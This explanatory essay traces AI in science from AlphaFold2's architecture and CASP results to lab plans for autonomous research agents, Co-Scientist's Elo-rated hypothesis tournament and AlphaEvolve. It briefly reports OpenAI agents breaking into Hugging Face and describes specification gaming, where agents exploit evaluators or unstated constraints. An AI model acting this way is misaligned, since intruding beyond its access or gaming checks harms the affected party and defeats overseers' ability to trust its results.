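# From AlphaFold2 to autonomous AI scientists: should AI assist science or do it?

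## What did AlphaFold2 do, and what did it leave to people?

AlphaFold2 is a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented it in 2020, and two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It is probably the best-known use of AI in science, but it solves only one kind of problem, and researchers do everything else.

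The leading AI laboratories have since begun to build general systems meant to do more of the research, including coming up with ideas and testing them. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay about the science programme he set up at DeepMind, Pushmeet Kohli (2026) described a move "toward AI that doesn't just facilitate science but begins to do science". Whether that move is wise depends on which parts of research AI takes over, how people check its results and who is responsible for them. AlphaFold2 is a good starting point because its work is easy to distinguish from people's work.

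### The steps of a research project

A research project has six steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the result and answering for the conclusion. For example, a microbiologist might choose to spend her grant on studying why some bacteria survive the antibiotic gentamicin. She guesses that a change in one protein protects them. She designs an experiment that could prove her wrong, such as putting the gene for the altered protein into bacteria that gentamicin normally kills, and runs it. If those bacteria survive, she still has to decide what that means, because the gene might protect them in a way she hadn't considered. When she publishes under her name, she becomes responsible for explaining the claim, correcting it if it turns out to be wrong and taking the blame if she was careless. Real projects repeat and reorder these steps, but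 the list is good enough for asking who did what.

A narrow prediction system is a model trained to answer one fixed kind of question, such as what shape a protein has given its sequence. An agent is a system built on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text). Given a goal and some tools, it plans its own steps and acts on the results. The scaffold is the code around the language model that supplies memory, tools, sub-agents and a procedure to follow. An AI research agent is an agent that carries out several steps of a research project.

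The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. In October 2026 its American branch, RCSB PDB, released a trial version of a server that lets agents search the archive (*Announcing a New Beta MCP Server*, 2026). An agent connected to it can run a search, read the results and use them to choose the next search. It could also call a narrow system as one of its tools. AlphaFold2, by contrast, has no goal and does not choose what to do next; it takes in a sequence, outputs a structure and stops.

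### The protein structure problem

Proteins drive the chemical reactions in living things and also serve as hormones, antibodies and building material. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, which generally come in 20 kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that strongly affects what the protein can do. Chains range from tens of amino acids to several thousand, and biologists call each amino acid in a chain a residue.

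The order of a protein's residues is easy to read from the DNA of its gene, but finding the protein's shape is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold2, reports that a single structure takes months to years of work. By then, experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while billions of sequences were known. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins.

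Researchers had been trying since the 1970s to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence. Some simulated the physical forces between the atoms, but this needed too much computing for even moderate-sized proteins. Others inferred the shape from what a protein had in common with its evolutionary relatives. That worked well when somebody had already solved the structure of a close relative, but poorly in most other cases.

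### How AlphaFold2 gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold2 mostly follows the evolutionary approach, with some geometry built into the network. The user supplies a sequence. Standard programs then search databases for sequences of related proteins and align them one per row, so that matching positions share a column. The network can also use a related protein's experimental structure, if one is available.

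The alignment holds information about shape because residues that touch tend to change together. If residues 20 and 95 touch in the folded protein, a mutation that puts a bulky amino acid at position 20 may spoil the fold unless position 95 gets a smaller one, so over many species the two columns show matching changes. Positions that are far apart in the chain but vary together are probably close in space.

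The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, works on two tables of numbers. One holds the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other has a cell for every pair of residues (90,000 cells for a protein of 300 residues), and these cells come to encode how the two residues lie relative to each other. The network updates both tables in each of 48 successive blocks. To move information from the alignment into the pair table, it multiplies the entries in two columns and sums over all the sequences, which brings out columns that vary together. It also uses the pair table to adjust how much residues influence one another when it next updates the alignment.

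The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residue A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. Jumper and colleagues therefore built this human knowledge of geometry into the network by having it update the cell for A and C from the cells for A and B and for B and C.

A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly computes a shift and a rotation for each. The pieces don't have to form a connected chain during this process, which lets the module correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. The module also computes the angles of the side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone. Then the whole network runs again with its own output as an extra input,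 for four passes in all.

Jumper and colleagues extracted an intermediate structure after every block, 192 per protein, to see how the shape develops. The right structure for the protein LmrP appeared within the first few layers, but the structure for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, rearranged several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

AlphaFold2 gives each residue a confidence score, the pLDDT, from 0 to 100, along with its coordinates. The score estimates how well the predicted distances around that residue would match an experimental structure. The network can learn to make this estimate because its predictions are compared with experimental structures during training. On 10,795 protein chains from outside the training data, the correlation between the score and the true accuracy was 0.76. This is high enough that a biologist can rely on a core that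 scores 90 but not on a loop that scores 40.

AlphaFold2 learned from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, with a cut-off of 30 April 2018. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those together with the experimental structures. Training took about eleven days. The trained network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues.

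### The contest of 2020

Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested programs of this kind every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved or are still solving, and have not made public, so nobody can have trained a program on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Progress was slow from the mid-1990s until 2016, and the difficult proteins stayed out of reach, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*.

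At the fourteenth contest, CASP14, AlphaFold2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström, and the next best entry had 2.8. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. The error for one protein is the square root of the average squared distance between the predicted and experimental positions of each residue, once the two backbones are laid over each other. The published figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, which keeps flaws in the experimental structures from distorting the comparison but can also hide real mistakes. With all atoms counted, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångström. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes that AlphaFold2 also led on a summed score on the contest's website, with 244.0 against 92.1 for the runner-up. The runner-up was the group of David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington.

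Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold2 outside the contest, on 3,144 newer chains without a close match in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångström, somewhat worse than in the contest but still far better than the other entrants had managed on the contest's proteins. Kohli's claim that AlphaFold2 "essentially solved" the problem is fair for the typical protein, but *Where to From Here?* reports that the predictions were as accurate as experiment for only about 70% of the contest's targets.

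### The database and its users

Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research body near Cambridge, put the predictions online in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which anyone can use for free. By September 2026 it held over 260 million of them. That month's additions included several thousand pairs of viral proteins, for research on viruses that could cause pandemics.

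*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,501,953 visitors to the website so far, while Kohli speaks of more than three million scientists in 190 countries. Neither number measures how many findings came from this use. Experimenters use the predicted structures to interpret their own X-ray and electron-microscope data. *AlphaFold in practice*, a training series that EMBL-EBI scheduled for autumn 2026, presents researchers who use the structures to screen libraries of chemicals, study gentamicin resistance and annotate genes. In each case they combine the structures with experiments or other computational methods.

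The database also needs upkeep. Its predictions came from the April 2021 version of a list of sequences that biologists keep revising. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with the June 2025 version. The institute's staff have since updated the database to match the list, adding about 65.7 million structures and removing 39.3 million, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.

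### What the Nobel Prize honoured

On 9 October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, worth 11 million Swedish kronor (*They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures*, 2024). Half went to Baker "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". Baker works in the opposite direction from AlphaFold2, building proteins that don't exist in nature. He first succeeded in 2003, and his group has since designed proteins that can serve as drugs, vaccines and sensors. So half of what people often describe as a prize for AI went to research that had produced a new protein 17 years before AlphaFold2 appeared.

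Two of the people behind AlphaFold2 have since announced job changes. Jumper said in June 2026 that he would join Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to CNA's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. In August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

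### Who did which step

This section looks at the project that produced AlphaFold2 and the many projects that now use it. The table compares the first with the imaginary microbiologist's project.

| Step | Making AlphaFold2 | Studying gentamicin resistance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | DeepMind's leaders took up a problem that biologists had posed 50 years earlier | The microbiologist |
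| Forming a hypothesis | The team guessed which network design would work | The microbiologist, who can see in the predicted structure where a mutation sits |
| Designing a test | CASP's organisers | The microbiologist |
| Running it | AlphaFold2 predicted the structures and experimenters determined them | The microbiologist, in the laboratory |
| Interpreting the result | CASP's assessors and DeepMind's team | The microbiologist |
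| Answering for the conclusion | Jumper and colleagues, in print | The microbiologist and her co-authors |

AlphaFold2 appears in one cell of the middle column, where it does part of the work, and in the right-hand column it provides a clue. The table understates the human part because the Protein Data Bank, built through decades of other people's projects, does not fit into any single step. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), an essay on the Lasker medical research award that Hassabis and Jumper won before the Nobel, also describes AlphaFold's debt to experimental structural biology and credits the statistical methods that others had slowly developed.

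AlphaFold2 arguably does form hypotheses, since each of its over 260 million predicted structures is a claim that an experiment could refute. A prediction can save the microbiologist the years it might take to determine a structure, and it may well suggest an idea she would not otherwise have had. But the claims all have the same form and answer a question that someone else asked, and AlphaFold2 doesn't choose which ones are worth testing or test them.

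Testing AlphaFold's predictions matters, too. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *Yapay zekada biyoloji devrimi*, reported in September 2026 that laboratory tests on a herpes virus had confirmed only 30 of 83 protein complexes that AlphaFold had marked as high-confidence. The report is second-hand, complexes are harder to predict than single chains, and an experiment can fail to confirm a complex that really exists. Still, a researcher who had treated all 83 as established would have relied on 53 that the laboratory could not confirm.

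### Kohli's three conditions

AI has succeeded at protein folding but not at many other problems. Kohli says this is because protein folding had a vast search space, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of training data.

The search space matters because a chain can fold in far too many ways for any computer to try them all, which makes a learned shortcut very useful. The measurable goal matters both during and after training. During training, the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms gives the network an error to reduce, millions of times over. Afterwards, outsiders can use the same kind of number to judge the result, as they did at CASP. The microbiologist's question of why some bacteria survive gentamicin is different, because no number measures how far a proposed explanation is from the right one.

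AlphaFold2 needed both experimental structures and a huge number of protein sequences. One database its makers assembled covers 2.2 billion sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed that database and another large collection of sequences, then reran AlphaFold2 on the contest's proteins, mean accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few.

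The conditions seem to be a good guide to where a narrow prediction system could succeed, but they don't guarantee success. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, had the same search space and goal and much the same data, yet Kohli says it was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful. The other entrants in 2020 worked on the same problem and had errors of 2.8 ångström or more. AlphaFold2 did better because its team redesigned the network from the ground up.

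Someone also has to find a problem that meets the conditions and is worth the effort. Kohli's team looks for what he calls "root node" problems, bottlenecks whose solution would make many further discoveries possible. It prefers those that scientists don't expect to solve by traditional methods within ten years. People made these judgements about what matters in science and what is feasible before anyone trained a network.

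### What a predicted structure does not tell a biologist

AlphaFold2 predicts a single static structure for a protein, but not how the chain folds into it. Jumper and colleagues describe the output as the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which doesn't fully describe how the protein behaves in a cell. Many proteins change shape as they work, and cells attach chemical groups to them after assembly. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* reports that static predictions don't fully capture either.

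AlphaFold2 also predicts some protein structures poorly. Its accuracy drops sharply when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, because they contain too little variation to learn from. It is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other, different proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules, so later narrow systems now do part of what AlphaFold2 left out.

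Kohli lists protein function and movement among the problems his team is still working on. The database's home page displays a protein of the malaria parasite with a mean confidence score of 85.57 and the caption "May protect the malaria parasite against attack by the immune system." The score applies only to the protein's predicted shape. To find out whether the protein does protect the parasite, somebody has to do experiments on the parasite.

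## What do the leading AI laboratories say they want to build?

The leading AI laboratories say they want general systems that can carry out most of a research project while people set the goals. Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly describe AI that works on problems in biology, materials or mathematics, while OpenAI puts research on AI itself first. The two aims are easy to confuse because "AI researcher" can mean an AI that does research or a person who studies AI.

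### Automating AI research and automating other sciences

When an AI laboratory automates AI research, agents take over work from its staff. An agent might think of a way to improve a language model, write the code, train a test version and measure how well it performs. The agent can run the whole experiment itself because all of this happens on computers. A microbiologist's agent can't do that unless somebody connects it to a robotic laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026) says that the company's language model, Claude, can help people design proteins faster on a computer, but that testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

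The consequences differ too. An agent that finds a better way to train language models helps build better agents, which may find further improvements, whereas a new antibiotic doesn't speed up the search for the next one in this way. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), which OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) defines as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems".

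For the same reason, success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the other. An agent that reliably monitors a language model's training may still be bad at designing an experiment on bacteria.

### Google DeepMind: from single problems to hypotheses

Kohli's team at Google DeepMind began by picking "root node" problems one at a time and building a system for each. Two of these systems were AlphaFold2 and GNoME, which predicts which arrangements of atoms would form a stable material. Kohli reports that GNoME produced 2.2 million new candidate materials, including 380,000 that it predicted to be stable enough for possible use in future technologies. Like AlphaFold2, GNoME is a narrow prediction system. People decide what to do with its output, and they still have to make and test the promising materials.

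In 2025 Google launched the AI co-scientist, a system of several agents built on its Gemini 2.0 language model. A researcher gives it a goal, and it draws on published papers to propose new hypotheses and plan experiments, two steps that AlphaFold2 left to the microbiologist. Kohli's team tested some of its biomedical hypotheses in the laboratory with partners including Imperial College London and Stanford University, and he calls the results "promising".

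Kohli expects later systems to design and refine their own experiments and find their own data, possibly by moving around in the physical world, though "with human oversight, of course". He also thinks AI will "help shape the research agenda itself" by raising questions that nobody has thought to ask.

Yet he says in the same essay that today's systems are "a tool in the hands of scientists". When he remarks that AI "begins to do science", he seems to be describing systems he expects in the future, since he writes that DeepMind is "moving toward" such AI. He ends by comparing AI to the telescope, which didn't make astronomers obsolete. The comparison doesn't suit the systems he predicts, because a telescope can't suggest where to point it.

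Kohli thinks people will become "the architects of questions", because scientists who work with hypothesis-generating agents have found that they must specify a problem very precisely. Otherwise, the agent tends to find a solution that breaks an assumption they never wrote down. For example, a microbiologist who asks for a chemical that kills gentamicin-resistant bacteria, but forgets to add that patients must be able to take it, might get a disinfectant. It isn't clear how long people would keep this role if AI also starts to find the questions, and Kohli doesn't settle this. He gives no date for an autonomous scientist, although he predicts that within five years AI will have enabled dozens of breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize.

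### Anthropic: help with the work between discoveries

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would speed up biology and medicine enough to produce a "compressed 21st century". The company's early products were more modest. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a set of add-ons. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes them as making Claude "a better scientific collaborator".

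In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Jonah Cool, who runs its life sciences partnerships, and Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute told Fortune (2026) that the institutes were using agents to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate work, tasks that can add years to a project. On this view, an agent can be very useful to science without making a discovery.

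Anthropic has since moved closer to doing research itself. The trade publication R&D World reports that in April Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that builds AI tools for choosing drug targets, designing molecules and planning clinical trials. On 30 June it released Claude Science, an app that gathers a scientist's databases, code and computing power in one place. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* reports that the app's agents can run an analysis from start to finish, and that another agent checks the citations and mathematics.

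The work on protein design shows how a general agent and narrow systems can work together. Narrow models can already design small proteins that bind to a chosen target and rank them by how likely they are to work. But computational experts generally have to spend days or weeks running these models and passing results between them. Claude can do some of this, which also makes the work possible for people who aren't experts.

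Anthropic still presents scientists as being in charge. On the product page, *Claude Science (beta)*, one customer says the app produces literature reviews and analyses that are "ready for team critique". Another says it found a viral contaminant in genetic data after the team had puzzled over the problem for most of a year. Anthropic chose these testimonials, so they are poor evidence of how well the app works, but they show how the company wants people to see it.

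### Smaller companies and automated laboratories

Smaller organisations often use bolder names for similar systems. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes several of them. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built an agent, Robin, that searched the literature for a possible treatment for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. In November 2025 FutureHouse launched a company, Edison Scientific, to sell this kind of work. The Autoscience Institute built its agent, Carl, to speed up AI research. People call both Robin and Carl "AI scientists", although the two agents have different purposes.

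Sakana AI, a Japanese company, named its system The AI Scientist. When the company announced the system, it said that the role of human scientists would not shrink and that they would "move up the food chain". The phrase is vague, but presumably it means that people would direct research and agents would carry it out.

Automated laboratories can carry out the physical experiments that AI agents cannot do themselves. Three American government laboratories, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, have developed fully automated, AI-driven laboratories for materials research. These make a closed loop possible, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without a person deciding in between.

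### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI has given dates for its aims. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describing the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

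Pachocki gave more detail in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* summarises. People could delegate tasks to the intern system that would take a person a few days. The 2028 system would consist of many agents working on problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and even economics and politics. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with people "in charge and setting the goals".

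OpenAI changed its wording in June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction of our research", working "in tandem with our own researchers". They added, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and argued that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

On 6 September OpenAI said it had met its first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The March 2028 target is now an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. Deep learning is the method behind today's language models, and Pachocki describes alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.

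| Date of statement | What OpenAI expected by March 2028 | Field of research |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system that delivers larger research projects autonomously | Reporters disagreed |
| March 2026 | Many agents that solve complex problems, with people setting the goals | Many sciences, and even economics and politics |
| June 2026 | AI doing a significant fraction of the research alongside people | OpenAI's own research |
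| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Deep learning and alignment |

The date has stayed the same, and OpenAI repeated it in September even though it had paused some training that summer after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI now promises less for that date. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted the June plan as a retreat from fully autonomous research, which is partly right. OpenAI no longer stresses autonomy, and "a significant fraction" could mean a fifth of its research or nearly all of it, so it would be hard for the company to fall short. However, Pachocki had already said in March that people should set the goals, and the June plan still lists an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals.

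The September claim about the intern also needs some care, because OpenAI judged its own success and its definition sets no minimum success rate. Unlike Pachocki's description in March, the definition also requires that the tasks be "well-defined" and that a person direct the work. By OpenAI's count, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The claim is still defensible, because an intern can need help with a day's work. But it doesn't mean that OpenAI can leave an agent alone for several days and expect a sound result.

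### Why OpenAI puts AI research first

After the October livestream, reporters disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. eWeek took it to mean original scientific research in general, while The Information took it to mean AI that does research to improve itself. The list of sciences Pachocki gave in March supports eWeek's reading, and OpenAI's later statements support The Information's.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on the same day as the claim about the intern, is the clearest statement of OpenAI's priorities. Pachocki lists three "north stars" for the company. The first, which he calls "by far the most urgent", includes building an automated AI researcher and using it to work on alignment. The second is to deliver the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth. He also says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that, but has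 chosen not to because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more pressing.

He gives both a competitive and a safety reason for this choice. He sees self-improvement as the only way for OpenAI to remain at the frontier. He also thinks that alignment is a hard research problem that people may need AI's help to solve, and that they will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI.

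These reasons conflict with the rest of his essay. Pachocki says no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had published this warning alongside its account of how AI was speeding up its research. Every other laboratory could use the competitive argument too, and if they all acted on it, none would slow down. Pachocki seems to recognise this, because he also asks for mandatory safety standards and international coordination. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and in November it said its reports on the subject shouldn't be read as "an intention to pursue full RSI".

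Two researchers at Meta had already proposed a different aim in December 2025. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that self-improving AI is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. It calls for laboratories to train AI specifically to do AI research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. OpenAI also talks of working "in tandem", but its target is still a system that automates research under supervision, while Weston and Foerster want to improve AI's skill at collaboration.

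OpenAI is still pursuing other sciences. In October 2026 it published AI-generated results on 372 mathematics problems, followed by results in computer science and physics, according to the Romanian article *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*. It invited outside computer scientists to explain the computer science results in their own papers, and it let outside physicists decide when to publish the physics results.

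### What the laboratories leave to people

All three laboratories leave the choice of goals to people for now, but they give different reasons. One is that AI isn't good enough yet, which is why Pachocki said in March that he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". The other is that people should keep the choice even if AI could make it. Altman and Pachocki seem to mean this when they write that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". If only the first reason holds, people's role will shrink as the systems improve.

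OpenAI said in September that "people still set our research priorities". By its account, staff also choose which findings are worth following up and when to expand, halt or launch a system. This describes how the company works today, and OpenAI doesn't promise that people will always have these roles. Kohli is less strict about human control, since he wants human oversight but expects AI to help set the research agenda.

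AI may already be taking over some of the work of coming up with ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his or her own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

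This change is small and based on what a few people remember about their own work. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. But one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at generating ideas for much longer.

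## How does a system that proposes and tests its own hypotheses work?

Systems that propose and test hypotheses repeatedly generate many candidate ideas, judge or test each one, and use the better ones to generate more. Language models have made it easy to generate ideas, since a model can write dozens of hypotheses about gentamicin resistance in a few minutes. Finding out which ones are good is harder. Co-Scientist, AlphaEvolve, The AI Scientist and a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden judge or test their ideas in different ways.

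### Co-Scientist: a tournament of ideas

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the goal can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and it can include constraints such as what the scientist's laboratory can do. The system turns the goal into criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

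A Supervisor agent then divides the computing time among six kinds of agent. All of them run on the Gemini language model but have different instructions, and they can call outside tools such as AlphaFold.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers, summarises them, and simulates debates between experts, with the language model playing every part. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards obviously bad ideas after a quick check, then searches the literature to judge whether the rest are correct and new. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately. For example, the hypothesis that an altered protein pumps gentamicin out of bacteria might assume that the protein sits in the cell's membrane and that gentamicin fits through the protein.

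The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and decides which is better. It uses a debate of several turns for the top-ranked hypotheses and a single quick comparison for the others. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and pair similar hypotheses for comparison.

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the best existing ones. It never overwrites the originals, so a revision that makes an idea worse has to compete against the idea it came from. Finally, the Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. The language model itself doesn't change during a run. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug against ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. If only 90% of reviews mention that a candidate drug can't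 pass from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent adds an instruction to check for this in every later review.

Co-Scientist stops when it has produced a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview that suggests experiments. People then choose which hypotheses to test and do the laboratory work themselves. Scientists can also step in earlier by changing the goal, reviewing hypotheses or entering their own in the tournament. For a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert clinician spent less than an hour on the initial goal and about three hours choosing from the results. In one round, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five to test in the laboratory.

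### How the tournament keeps score

The Ranking agent uses the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the score that each player should expect from a match, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the match, both ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

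new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant that limits how far one match can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice in chess. In Co-Scientist, every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. Suppose a new hypothesis is matched against one rated 1,400. The difference of 200 points, divided by 400, is 0.5. Ten to the power of 0.5 is about 3.16, so the new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / 4.16, or 0.24. If it wins and K is 32, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), which is about 24 points. Its rating rises to 1,224, and its opponent's falls to 1,376. If the higher-rated hypothesis had won, it would have gained only about 8 points, and the new one would have lost the same number.

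This method sorts a long list of hypotheses efficiently. The system doesn't need to compare every pair, and a good new hypothesis can rise quickly by beating highly rated ones.

### Why a high rating is not evidence of truth

Co-Scientist uses a language model to choose the winner by comparing arguments, without new experimental data, whereas in chess the rules determine who has won. The ratings are also purely relative, so if the microbiologist's list contains 20 explanations and all are false, one will still rank first.

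The judge also has the same blind spots as the agents that write the hypotheses, because they all use the same model. If Gemini has learned a false claim from published papers, the Generation agent may build a hypothesis on it, and the Ranking agent may rate that hypothesis highly for agreeing with the literature. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is "not based on independent ground truth".

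The researchers checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were generally more likely to be correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. Nobody can run the same check on an open research question, because the answer isn't known yet.

Tests of the separate agents also found weaknesses. Without web search, the Reflection agent gave published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With web search, the average fell to a more sensible 2.38. Search helped much less with judging whether an answer was right. When the agent reviewed one correct and one incorrect GPQA answer, it favoured the correct one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

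Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist wrote late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that more computing time produces better ideas. The system may also be learning to write hypotheses that its own judge rates highly, since the Meta-review agent passes on lessons from the debates. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the ratings don't show how much each contributes.

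*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes limiting each claim about such a system to what the evidence supports. Some of Co-Scientist's drug candidates have worked on cells in a dish, which supports the claim that the system "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". By the same standard, if a hypothesis has only won its matches, the evidence supports only the claim that a language model ranked it above its rivals.

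### AlphaEvolve: selection by a program's score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, replaces the debating judge with a computer program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve* as an "evolutionary coding agent". It looks for better solutions to a problem by repeatedly changing the code that produces them.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any proposed solution. Suppose a mathematician wants to place ten points in a square so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. Her first program might scatter the points at random. Her evaluator would run the program, measure the distance between each pair of points and return the smallest as the score.

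AlphaEvolve stores programs and their scores in a database. In each round, it selects a program to improve and puts it in a prompt with the problem description, some earlier programs and their scores. The language model replies with edits that replace particular blocks of code, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program. If the program scores well, it enters the database and can become the starting point for a later round.

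*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation and the evaluator determining which programs survive. If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill with slight variations on one idea, and the search might get stuck. So it also considers how programs differ in features such as length and complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. A program that scores a little lower may survive because it works in an unusual way.

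The score has to be automatic because the method relies on trying a great many edits, and a person would take far too long to judge them all. Many of the edits make the program worse or stop it from running. A language model could judge them quickly, but over many rounds, selection would favour any program that the model mistakenly scored too highly. By contrast, the evaluator can calculate the smallest distance between ten points exactly.

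Even an exact score measures only what somebody remembered to include. If the mathematician's evaluator doesn't check that the points are inside the square, the best-scoring program will place them far apart, outside it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions. This is the difficulty Kohli described, in which an agent breaks an assumption that nobody wrote down.

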